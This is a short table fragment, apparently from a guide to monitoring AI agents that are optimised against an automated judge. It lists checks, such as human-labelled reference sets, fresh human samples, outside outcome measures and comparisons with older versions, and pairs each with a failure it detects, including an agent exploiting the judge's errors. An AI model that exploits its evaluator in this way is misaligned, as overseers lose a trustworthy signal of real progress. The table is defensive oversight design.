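| The response to a small, deliberate change in the judge, at intervals | Feedback strength near the current state |
| The current judge's scores on a fixed, human-labelled set | A changed judge |
| Fresh human labels on a random sample of current outputs | Errors the agent has learned to exploit |
| An outcome measured outside the loop, for rejected changes as well as accepted ones | Approval without progress, and improvements the judge rejects |
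| Comparisons with versions from several rounds ago, not only the last one | Cycles in which every version beats its predecessor |
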